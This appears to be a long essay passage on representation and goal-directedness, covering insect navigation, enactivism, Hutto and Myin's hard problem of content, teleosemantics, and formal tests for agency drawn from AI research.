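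A cricket's ears are on its front legs, connected by an air-filled tube. Sound reaches each eardrum directly and also through the tube from the other side, and the two waves strengthen or cancel each other depending on where the singer is. This works well only near the pitch of the cricket's own species' song, since the tube is the wrong length for other pitches. In Webb's model, a neuron on each side responds to its own ear, and whichever reaches its firing threshold first turns the animal to that side. The song comes in short pulses, and the neurons need the gaps between pulses to recover. If the rhythm is wrong, they rarely start firing anew, so the animal rarely turns.

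The robot had microphones and a circuit that imitated the tube. It found its way to a loudspeaker playing a suitable song and ignored songs with the wrong rhythm, although it had no separate component for recognizing songs. When two loudspeakers played at once, it usually went to one of them without comparing the two, although its behavior looked like a choice.

Real crickets seem to do more internal processing than Webb's robot did. Stefan Schöneich, Konstantinos Kostarakos and Berthold Hedwig recorded from cricket brains and in 2015 described a small circuit that responds selectively to the right interval between pulses. The robot shows that a simple mechanism can produce the behaviour, but finding out which mechanism crickets use requires studying crickets.

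Desert ants are a harder case for anyone who wants to do without representations. An ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* wanders over bare ground until it finds food, then runs home in a nearly straight line. If a researcher picks it up at the food and releases it somewhere else, it runs in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken it home from the food, and then starts searching for a nest that isn't there. It can't be following a scent trail or heading for something it sees at the nest. Biologists call this ability path integration. Whatever form the calculation takes in the ant's brain, its result has to approximate the sum

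$$\mathbf{H} = -\sum_k d_k\,(\cos\varphi_k,\ \sin\varphi_k),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the $k$-th stretch of the outward journey, $\varphi_k$ is its compass direction and $\mathbf{H}$ is the way home.

The ant gets its directions largely from the pattern of polarized light in the sky. To find out how it measures distance, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder, then changed the length of their legs for the journey back. Ants on stilts made of pig bristle ran about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest, and ants with shortened legs ran less than 6. The ants had evidently kept some measure of their steps on the way out. The measure was accurate for the outward walk, but the ants ended up in the wrong place when they relied on it with altered legs. Allen's running total of its own movements had the same weakness.

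Researchers have found a signal of this kind in flies and interfered with it. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman published recordings from fruit flies that walked on a floating ball with their heads held still. Neurons in the middle of the fly's brain form a ring, and one patch of the ring is active at any moment. As the fly turns, the patch moves around the ring like a compass needle. It keeps tracking the fly's turns in complete darkness, although errors build up. Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues later moved the patch artificially, and the flies turned in the direction that brought it back to where it had been.

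The patch represents the fly's present heading. A 2024 study by Peter Mussells Pires, Maimon and colleagues identified neurons whose activity marks the heading the fly is trying to keep. When the researchers rotated the fly's virtual surroundings, the compass patch shifted, but the activity of these neurons stayed roughly where it was. The researchers could make a fly walk in a direction they chose by stimulating these neurons at particular points. Other cells compare the two signals and steer the fly accordingly.

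This closely resembles the stored number in van Gelder's step-by-step governor, although the fly's neurons work continuously and in parallel. As with Toto's destination, changing one identifiable state changes where the fly goes, so the fly has a represented goal. These experiments don't show that the fly also stores its purpose in walking that way.

### What a representation has to do

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey proposed a test that many representations in cognitive science would fail. A theorist who calls part of a system a representation has to say what job the part does *as* a representation, beyond passing on a cause. The firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but we learn nothing by saying that it represents the shooter's finger. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) explain in *Prospects of enactivist approaches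 to intentionality and cognition* that Ramsey worries a loose enough notion of representation covers anything that an input activates and that affects later processing. Researchers could then call whatever they found inside an animal a representation.

A map does represent something. Its parts are related to one another as the places are, and that match is why it helps a traveller. Ramsey accepts internal states that work like this as representations, and the fly's compass is a good candidate. Its neurons form a ring, directions form a circle, and neighbouring positions on the ring stand for neighbouring directions. When the patch of activity moves a quarter of the way round, it records a quarter turn, and the fly uses the patch's position to steer.

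The neurons in Webb's robot are much more like firing pins. The first one to reach its threshold causes a turn, and we can fully explain the turn without mentioning what the neuron stands for. The governor falls somewhere between a firing pin and a map. Its arms rise gradually as the engine speeds up, so Bechtel could call them a one-dimensional map, while a follower of Ramsey could call them a firing pin that moves smoothly. They disagree about how much a state must do before it is useful to call it a representation, and more measurements wouldn't settle that.

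The verdicts on the fly and on Beer's agent depend much more on facts about the mechanism. The patch on the fly's ring might have vanished in the dark, or the flies might have ignored it when the experimenters moved it. Either result would have counted against the idea that the patch guides them as a compass. Beer might have found a neuron whose activity followed the object's width and controlled the agent's response, and he says he would be willing to speak of representation if such states turned up. Both cases meet Schlicht and Starzak's condition for theories of this kind, that a claim about representation should be an empirical hypothesis that could prove wrong.

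By a loose standard of representation, almost anything that works can be said to have beliefs about its environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having such beliefs and updating them as sensory input arrives. They mention Beer's agent among the systems that seem to work without a model. The theorem covers apparent exceptions by allowing the beliefs to be trivial, and they stress that the interpretation comes partly from the observer. If such an interpretation were enough for representation, the dispute would end without anyone looking inside a machine.

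### Tasks that concern absent things

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a different complaint in "Doing Without Representing?" (1994), that the opponents of representation had picked easy examples. A governor is permanently connected to the engine it regulates, so it never has to respond to a speed that is absent. Other tasks, which Clark and Toribio called "representation-hungry", include thinking about things that are absent or merely possible, such as next year's holiday, and responding to abstract properties that have no common appearance. A burglar who takes only valuable things can't choose them by shape or colour, because a stamp and a necklace share neither.

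Beer admits that there is some truth in this criticism of his agent, which always has the object in view. He replies that a system can behave in ways its present surroundings don't dictate as long as it has internal states that change slowly enough. It can then react differently to the same sight depending on what happened earlier, and few people would call every internal state a representation. He and Paul Williams later evolved agents for a task with a delay. The agent watches one object fall, and later has to catch or avoid a second one depending on which of the two was larger. The first object has gone by then, so something has to preserve information about its size. Beer and Williams (2015) analysed these agents both as dynamical systems and by measuring how information about the sizes was distributed across the neurons over time, and they regarded the two descriptions as complementary.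 This eases the dispute somewhat, since a neuron's state can be part of a dynamical pattern and also carry information about something that is no longer there.

Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin doubt that representation-hungry tasks can advance the debate. In "Representation-Hunger Reconsidered" (2014), they argue that whether thought about absent things needs representations depends on whether simpler kinds of cognition need them. An absent thing can't act on a brain, so whatever guides the behaviour is present now, such as a change left by an earlier encounter. If a present state can guide an animal around a visible rock without having content, a lasting one might guide it back to a nest that is out of sight. They are right that absence alone doesn't prove that an internal state has content, and enactivists have separate arguments against content in basic minds. But they still accept that something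 inside the animal lasts and guides it, which is what matters to an engineer who wants to know whether a machine can do without memory.

Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld deny that a sharp line separates representation-hungry tasks from other tasks. Their 2018 paper "Reconceiving Representation-Hungry Cognition" treats planning and imagining as skilled activities that extend over time. At each stage the surroundings offer possibilities for action, which ecological psychologists call affordances, and small possibilities are nested inside larger ones. Kirsh's example of making tea for guests would fit this account fairly well. The host can boil water in the kettle and take cups from the cupboard, both as part of the larger activity of entertaining, and if he forgets how many people came, he can look into the room to check.

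The account explains the ant less well, because the ant has far less around it to rely on. The sky gives it a compass direction but doesn't show which direction leads home or how far away the nest is. After a researcher has moved it, the ant begins to search at a spot that looks no different from the bare ground around it. It stops there because of a record of its outward journey that it has carried with it.

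## What do enactivists put in place of representation?

A philosopher who denies that the ant's record of its journey is true or false still has to explain why the ant is running *home* and not just running. The original enactivists do this by tracing an organism's purposes to the work it does to stay alive, while the radical enactivists Hutto and Myin trace them to natural selection.

### Purpose from staying alive

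Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch founded enactivism with *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, enactivists hold that organisms "bring forth" their own environments. The usual example is sucrose, which would have the same chemical properties if nothing were alive, but is food only because some organisms live on it.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds sugar by swimming roughly straight for about a second, tumbling, and setting off in a random new direction. If there is more sugar around it than a few seconds ago, it delays the next tumble. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually drifts towards the sugar. It uses only a signal that rises and falls, and has no information about its position.

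Enactivists explain why this counts as pursuing something by pointing to the cell's organization. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called systems organized this way *autopoietic*, or self-producing. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, gives Varela's simplified definition, which requires that the system have a semipermeable boundary, that reactions inside the boundary produce that boundary, and that the same network of reactions regenerate the system's components. A cell also has *operational closure*, meaning that each process in it depends on other processes in it. For example, the enzymes make the membrane that keeps them together. A leaf needs sunlight, but sunlight is outside its closed network because nothing in the leaf produces it.

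Enactivists call this arrangement *precarious* because the processes would run down if separated. Unlike a stone, a cell lasts only while it keeps working, so some conditions are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks.

A candle flame is precarious too. It keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added the requirement of *adaptivity*, which means that the system must regulate itself according to whether its conditions are improving or getting worse. Enactivists call this regulation *sense-making* when it extends to the surroundings, as when the bacterium swims towards sugar. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami hold in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that the sugar's meaning for the bacterium, as something attractive, can't be reduced to its chemistry.

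None of this rules out internal states that carry information. *E. coli* compares past and present sugar concentrations using chemical tags on its receptors, and anyone who thinks the governor's arms represent the engine's speed would probably say that the tags represent the recent sugar concentration. Enactivists would disagree, but they also argue that even a perfect record of the sugar would not explain why more of it is better.

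### Three conditions on an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition of agency. They suggest that an agent, in ordinary usage, is a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms, and they draw three conditions for agency from this.

The first is *individuality*. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its membrane. A table, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

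The second, *interactional asymmetry*, requires the agent to be the source of what it does. It can't simply mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can statistics about what influences what settle the matter, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it interact with the air and with gravity in nearly the same way, except for a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry by what the agent can change:

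$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q.$$

In the first two equations, the state $S$ of the agent and the state $E$ of the environment affect each other under a set of conditions $Q$. In the third, the agent changes some of those conditions, $p$, during a period $T$. The environment typically doesn't change the conditions in an equivalent way. The diver changes them when she uses her muscles to leave the rock, and gravity then pulls her down.

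The third condition is *normativity*, which means that the activity must be able to succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the system itself. A bacterium meets this condition because it can fail to find food, whereas a planet doesn't because it can't fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple agents.

They test the conditions on five cases:

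| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

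On the resulting definition, an agent is a self-sustaining network of processes that changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes. The bacterium's goal of staying alive is implicit, since no part of the cell stores it. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem enforcing a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, would be an external constraint on the agent. A stored goal of this kind would therefore count against agency, whereas Fodor required a represented goal.

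Real bacteria fit the footnote badly. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. Its receptors respond to certain molecules whether or not those molecules benefit the cell, much as a fixed subsystem would. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the bacterium in their table has "metabolic-dependent" chemotaxis, and some bacteria steer partly by their own energy level. But the textbook bacterium following sugar is a doubtful example of their definition. The obvious explanation for its receptors is that they helped its ancestors leave more descendants.

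Reproduction causes a similar problem. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die, and self-maintenance doesn't explain why that counts as success. The definition allows norms that come from habits or culture, but the norm for spawning seems to come from neither.

It is also unclear how much the term "sense-making" covers. If it means only that a cell regulates itself, it is plausible but explains little about human minds, whereas a broader meaning that includes caring and interpreting explains more but is hard to believe of a bacterium. Kee blames some enactivists for this confusion, because they followed the philosopher Hans Jonas in describing single cells in terms of subjectivity and freedom. Kee would reserve the language of experience for sentient creatures.

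### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, do without sense-making and concentrate on content. Their "hard problem of content" is to explain how states that can be true or false could arise from what natural science has to offer. The argument runs as follows:

1. The only information that science offers a theory of basic minds is covariation, the regular occurrence of one thing with another.
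2. Covariation has no truth conditions.
3. Biological function does not supply truth conditions either.
4. So basic minds have no content.

Tree rings illustrate the first two premises. They covary with a tree's age, in the sense that knowing one changes the probabilities of the other:

$$P(\text{age}\mid\text{rings})\neq P(\text{age}).$$

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they are neither true nor false. If an odd summer produces two rings in one year, a forester may get the tree's age wrong, but that mistake is the forester's. A theorist could start from a richer kind of information that already has truth conditions, but Hutto and Myin reply that nobody has shown that any exists in nature.

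The third premise concerns *teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan and others developed to explain content by biological function. A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, so biology does supply standards of success and failure. On this view, a state in a frog's visual system may represent flies because natural selection preserved such states for helping frogs catch flies. Hutto and Myin reply with an argument from Fodor. The frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most of these were flies, and flies were food. Selection depended on how many flies the frogs ate, so it can't determine whether the state means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing".

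Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because frogs might have content that no existing theory explains. Hutto and Myin supply the missing step in a post on their later book, *Evolving Enactivism*, where they claim they can fully explain such abilities without content. This makes the conclusion an appeal to simplicity that depends on how good their explanation is.

### Replies to the argument

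Roberts (2013), reviewing Hutto and Myin's 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found its criticisms largely compelling but noticed that it left out Fodor's own theory of content. Suppose cows cause a certain state in an animal's brain, and horses sometimes cause it on dark nights. Fodor says the state means "cow" if horses cause it only because cows do, while cows would still cause it if horses did not. Adding this condition to covariation leaves room for error, because a horse can cause a state that means "cow". Roberts suspects Hutto and Myin would group the theory with other covariation theories, but thinks they would need to explain why the extra condition doesn't help.

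The philosopher Mohan Matthen accepts that covariation is not content but thinks the hard problem starts from a mistake. Matthen's *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* locates content in the way a system uses its states. Suppose Sally believes that *p* and that if *p* then *q*. We expect her to come to believe that *q*. Covariation doesn't guarantee this, but Sally's mind makes her states interact as their logic requires. Matthen makes a similar point about vision. Some cells detect circles and lines, and a brain area that recognizes faces becomes active only when these shapes are arranged in the right way. So a theory of content may need only the right kind of system, without any richer information for it to use.

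A radical enactivist could object that only things with content can have a logic, so Matthen has assumed what needed explaining. The face example isn't open to this objection, because we can describe the cells as responding to an arrangement of shapes without mentioning logic. But then it's unclear why we should mention content either.

Teleosemanticists answer Fodor's frog in different ways. Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the state. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed food, so on her view the state means something like "food there, now" and is false when the frog snaps at a lead pellet. Karen Neander thought it meant "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet. This disagreement suggests that function does not fix a precise content, but it is weaker evidence that there is no content at all. If the state occurs when nothing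 is there, it is false on both readings. Hutto and Myin can call that a failure of function rather than a falsehood, and no experiment on frogs would distinguish the two descriptions.

Mendes Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, avoids the problem by treating content inside the brain as a tool that scientists use in their models, so nobody has to find it in nature. Hutto and Myin might well accept this, since on this view nothing in the frog's head is true or false.

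Matthen's more practical objection is based on how animals learn. A dog that expects its food at five o'clock and doesn't get it sits by its bowl, whines, pesters its owner and slobbers. One learned association controls all these responses, and Matthen takes this as a reason to think that the dog has a discrete representation, since it is hard to see how learning could have rewired each response separately. Hutto and Myin can reply that some bodily expectations have no content, meaning that they don't present anything as being the case. This reply suits a habit better than the dog's expectation, because the dog can respond to the missing meal in several ways.

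Matthen also thinks that Hutto and Myin rely too heavily on a few robots from the 1990s and earlier. He agrees with them that Brooks's machines store no information, but all three are wrong about at least one of those machines, Allen, which stored the angle and distance to its target.

### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin replace content with *ur-intentionality*, the ability to target something without representing it as being any particular way. For example, a frog's visual state targets flies because natural selection preserved that state for helping frogs catch flies. Hutto and Myin took this idea from Millikan's theory but dropped the claim that the state has content.

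This avoids the question of whether the frog sees a fly or food. Matthen points out that if you wrestle with someone who is the tallest man in Regina, you are wrestling with the tallest man in Regina, whether you know it or not. In the same way, a frog that targets a fly also targets food and a small dark thing, because they are all the same object. Matthen means this as an objection, because if cognition is just interaction, it is unclear what makes it different from wrestling. The best answer available to Hutto and Myin is the history of selection. Frogs snap the way they do because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, so a snap at a pellet can count as a failure.

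Thompson, who helped found the original version of enactivism, also rejects internal representations but thinks Hutto and Myin give up too much. In a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Thompson (2018) argues that things appear to an animal in some particular way, which depends on its body, skills and needs, and counts this as a non-representational kind of content. The disagreement is partly about the word "content", which Hutto and Myin reserve for what can be true or accurate. But they still have to account for appearances. Roberts asks what they can say about illusions. A straight stick looks bent in water, and it is hard to call that a misperception if perception is never accurate or inaccurate.

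Hutto and Myin describe basic minds as interest-driven and skilful. In a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Tom Froese (2014), who studies artificial life and defends original enactivism, objects that the book doesn't explain what makes something an organism's interest, or what a skill or an agent is. Past selection can help explain why an organism has its abilities, but only present processes can explain how it responds now.

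Imagine that chemists assembled an exact copy of *E. coli* molecule by molecule. It would swim up a sugar gradient and starve without food, so an original enactivist could say that it was looking for food. But if directedness comes from a history of selection, the copy isn't directed at anything. This case favours Froese, while the salmon and the inedible chemicals favour Hutto and Myin. It seems likely that self-maintenance explains why some things are good for an organism now, and selection explains why it has the particular responses it has. Froese thinks the two schools should combine their efforts, and this would be one way to do it.

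According to Hutto and Myin, content comes with language and culture. Creatures without content can already imitate others and attend to what others are attending to. Once they have public symbols, they can make claims and hold one another to a standard of getting things right. A child who calls a cow a horse and is corrected is learning such a standard. Critics suspected that this account was circular, because nobody could learn these practices without already having thoughts with content. Hutto and Myin reply that ur-intentionality is enough to begin learning them.

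Other critics, including Lawrence Shapiro, argued that if the hard problem defeats every other naturalistic theory, it must defeat this one too. Hutto and Myin reply that it defeats only theorists who limit themselves to a narrow set of resources, and that they themselves can use anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences without reducing them to something more basic. This reply weakens their original argument, because if they may take social norms as given, a teleosemanticist can ask to do the same with biological norms. Thompson adds that they have offered only a proposal for an account, with no detailed model of how social practices produce content.

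### Can a machine have goals of its own?

Some robot vacuum cleaners return to their charging dock when the battery runs low, which looks like a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Original enactivists think the two differ in an important way, because the robot's parts do not produce one another and the robot does not fall apart when its battery goes flat. It can be recharged a year later and start again. Barandiaran and colleagues say that robots usually count as individuals only because of their mechanical structure, or because people judge their performance by some standard. On this view, the robot has no goals of its own because nothing is at stake for it. But it still cleans the floor, so we cannot use this conclusion to predict what a machine will reliably bring about.

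Original enactivists disagree about whether a machine could ever qualify. The 2009 definition does not mention life or chemistry, and the paper proposing it expressly allows for agents without a metabolism. Thompson also thinks a robot may one day be autonomous and adaptive. Froese, however, limits basic minds to living beings, no matter how intelligent a robot's behaviour is and even if artificial evolution produced it. He holds that an organism's concern for anything depends on its being mortal, and that no description of what its parts do could capture that concern.

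Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models fail the 2009 test. A language model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms, and is only partly the source of its interactions. They call it a linguistic automaton, though they think it can still change how people act. Many people now run these models as agents that work for hours without instructions, which makes the third failing less clear. The other two remain, because stopping the program leaves its weights intact on a disk. A program that had to earn the money for its own computing would depend more on what it did, but it would still not be precarious in the way a cell is.

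Ur-intentionality may be easier for a machine to have. Hutto and Myin tie it to biological function, so applying it to machines goes beyond their theory, although Froese complains that they already discuss robots and insects almost interchangeably. Beer's agents are the simplest case, since an artificial form of selection preserved the networks that caught circles. Training by reward usually adjusts a single network instead of selecting among many. Even so, the network has its weights because similar weights earned high scores earlier, which resembles how selection explains the frog's eye. If the resemblance is close enough, a trained network could be directed at something without being alive or storing a goal.

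The difficulty about the frog would then apply to the network too. Suppose engineers train a robot to collect drinks cans, and every can it meets in training is red. Its training history does not determine whether it is directed at cans or at red things, and the engineers may not find out until it meets a blue can or a red shoe.

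## When does a system that stores no goal still have one?

A falling stone reliably reaches the ground without storing that outcome as a goal. If reliably reaching an outcome were enough for an implicit goal, every falling stone would have one. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests, and computer scientists have turned some of them into formulas. The tests often give different results, even for very simple systems.

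### Prediction, selection and control

Dennett tests for a goal by whether attributing it helps predict behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, a method Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. Because we could say that even a stone wants to reach the ground, the test is more useful if it compares descriptions. A goal is then real if attributing it predicts behaviour better than rival descriptions do.

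Dennett argues in *True Believers* that human behavior has real patterns that only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see. He imagines a Martian who predicts behavior without thinking in those terms, by calculating the movement of every particle on Earth. A human overhears someone promise by telephone to bring the boss home to dinner, and predicts that a car with two people in it will soon pull up outside. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same answer, so the human's success looks to it like a miracle. The human's prediction would still come true if a road were closed, because the driver would take another.

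In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", under which a system has a goal only if the goal covers a set of cases that no single mechanical explanation does. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The goal of getting food covers all of these cases, but no single chemical explanation covers them and nothing else. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanical explanation covers every occasion on which it closes its switch.

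Under the selection test, a system's goal is the effect its mechanism was selected for. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, says that the *proper function* of a type of thing is, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. People blink whenever something comes too close to their eyes, usually for no benefit. The reflex still has the function of keeping dirt out, because the few useful blinks are why it has survived. Her *In Defense of Proper Functions* adds that a device can have a function it cannot perform, as a malformed heart does.

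By the control test, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and despite disturbances. Virgo and colleagues give a formal version. Let $h$ be the rule that takes the joint state of a system and its surroundings to the next state, and let $G$ be a "good set", such as all the states in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The system is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of states $R$ with

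$$h(R)\subseteq R\subseteq G.$$

If the system starts in $R$, it stays there, and therefore stays in $G$. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses $G$. This makes the condition easy to meet. A stone in a ditch meets it if $G$ is the set of states in which the stone is in the ditch, and a marble in a bowl even returns to the bottom after a push. In 1890, William James separated such cases by whether the system finds another route when its path is blocked. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in between, but Romeo finds a way over the wall to Juliet.

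### Five cases

The digger wasp is a famous test case. The female drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull it inside. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. She did this in each of about forty trials. Fabre also found another colony whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, but popular accounts usually leave this out.

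| Case and supposed goal | Does the goal predict better than rivals? | Did selection favour this effect? | Same end despite disturbances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone: reach the ground | No, physics does better | No | From any height, but a shelf stops it |
| Thermostat: keep the room at 20 degrees | About equally well | Yes, by its designers | Yes, within the heater's power |
| Digger wasp: feed her young | Usually, but not in Fabre's trials | Yes | Not if someone keeps moving the cricket |
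| Bacterium: reach more sugar | Doubtful, a simple rule does as well | Yes | Yes, from most positions |
| Chess program: win | Yes, by far | Yes, by its designers | Yes, against weaker players |

The wasp passes the selection test even while she is failing, but the rule "inspect whenever the cricket is at the entrance" would predict her fortieth trial better than a goal would. The rule "tumble later when sugar is rising" predicts the bacterium's swimming at least as well as a desire for sugar does. Dennett's chess program is an easy case if the goal is winning. Its tendency to bring its queen out early, however, passes the prediction test and fails the selection test, because it was a by-product that nobody chose.

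Selection history is the best guide to what counts as a failure, and it lets us say that the wasp's routine has gone wrong. But a machine's history is only evidence of what it will do next, since an exact copy with no history would behave the same way.

### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan's work on animal signals blurs the line between storing a goal and lacking one. A grocery list can direct a shopper or describe what is already in the bag. If the list and the bag differ, the shopper has made a mistake in the first case and the list is wrong in the second. A hen's food call both directs and describes. Hens have kept making the call because it brings chicks to food, so it directs chicks to come and eat. It works only if there is food, so it also describes food as being there. A chick doesn't have to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat, because the call leads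 straight to running. Millikan calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks the honeybee's dance is another.

In a bacterium, the same chemical change registers falling sugar and makes the cell tumble, so this signal could both describe the cell's surroundings and direct its behavior. If so, the cell has a state that directs it but no separate record of a goal that it could combine with new information. The fruit fly, by contrast, stores its intended heading separately from its present one. This suggests that some systems fall between storing a goal and storing none.

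In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are two-way, then the core of theories like Millikan's implies that all representations are. Calling a representation two-way would then not distinguish simple minds from sophisticated ones. But the fly and the bacterium would still differ, because an experimenter can change the fly's intended heading without changing its sense of where it is facing.

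### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a *device*, it looks up each move in a table, using only its last move and what is directly in front of it. If it is an *agent*, it is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

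$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed moves averaged over the possible goals and error rates, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over the possible devices.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to one because that balloon was so hard to reach. In another trial, the triangle started towards one balloon and then switched to another. A device fitted this path better unless the observer's hypotheses included agents that change their minds.

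For Orseau and colleagues, a system can count as an agent without planning. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well without searching through future moves. Saying that it "wants to win at go" is much shorter than describing it as a device, which would require listing a huge number of weights.

### What if actions had different effects?

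*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

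Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. We can also find out whether the mouse values being on the right for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, position was only a means.

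A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reward. The policy usually won't adapt after training stops, but the training process would have produced a different policy for a changed environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which is close to the idea behind the selection test.

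A network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. If its input includes the results of its earlier actions, it may detect that those actions now have different effects and adjust. Language models often correct themselves this way during a task.

### How strongly does a system pursue a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Given a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes, they construct model agents that pursue $U$ with different degrees of competence $\beta$ and are otherwise as random as possible. If $n$ actions are available at each step, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

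$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}{1/n}\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model agent would take the action $a_t$ in the state $s_t$.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, knows which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. A model agent goes towards the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta=\ln 2$. The score is therefore

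$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

One can also use the measure to find the utility function that best fits a policy, but this may not be the one the policy was trained on. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for reaching a target region beside a cliff, enlarging the region in steps. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest target squares, so their behavior looked aimed at only those.

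Means can also look like ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy that can affect a final outcome only through certain intermediate steps scores at least as high for the steps as for the outcome. The experiment that disconnects the mouse's position from the cheese is one way to tell means from ends.

A low score may also mean only that a system lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

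$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $R$ is the total reward. If random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model averages 16 cm, then its goal-directedness is 0.5. This score would be the same even if a more skilful builder could reach 18 cm.

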